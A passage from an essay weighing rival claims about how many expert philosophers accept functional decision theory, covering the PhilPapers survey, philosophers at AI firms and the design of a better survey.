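Bentham's Bulldog also argued from authority, claiming that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero" and that we should be sceptical of views that nearly every relevant expert has considered and rejected. He originally put the number at one because he assumed that Levinstein accepted the theory, but later added a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't. If that is right, one of the two people who defended FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy* wasn't persuaded by it, and publishing a defence of a theory is even weaker evidence of believing it than it seems.

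A reader on LessWrong replied that this idea of an expert is 15 years out of date. The reader claimed that the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a "significant chunk" of them accept some form of FDT.

No survey supports either claim. The PhilPapers survey asked philosophers only which boxes they would take, which doesn't separate followers of FDT from followers of EDT. Both claims are impressions, one from a well-connected critic ("literally zero") and the other from an anonymous supporter ("a significant chunk"). The essay's claim that experts have considered FDT at length is doubtful too. The two critiques it recommends are a blog post by Schwarz and a note by MacAskill, who called his note sloppier than a philosophy paper should be.

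Philosophers do work in the AI industry. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists decision theory among the subjects on which AI raises questions, and suggests that Amanda Askell of Anthropic may be the most visible philosopher in the industry. But a job at an AI company does not show that someone has studied decision theory, or which version they prefer. Dai has complained that AI companies are trying to build safe systems without professional philosophers, and Askell was the only exception he knew of. He may have missed some, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession's best members have moved to industry.

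A useful survey would define experts by what they have written or can explain about decision theory, wherever they work. It would include the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem and the Bomb case as well as the original problem, because FDT and EDT give different answers in those two cases. It would also need to ask philosophers at AI companies what they believed before they took the job. Some of the companies' safety researchers came out of the community that made FDT popular, so a majority for FDT among them might not be independent of the majority on LessWrong.
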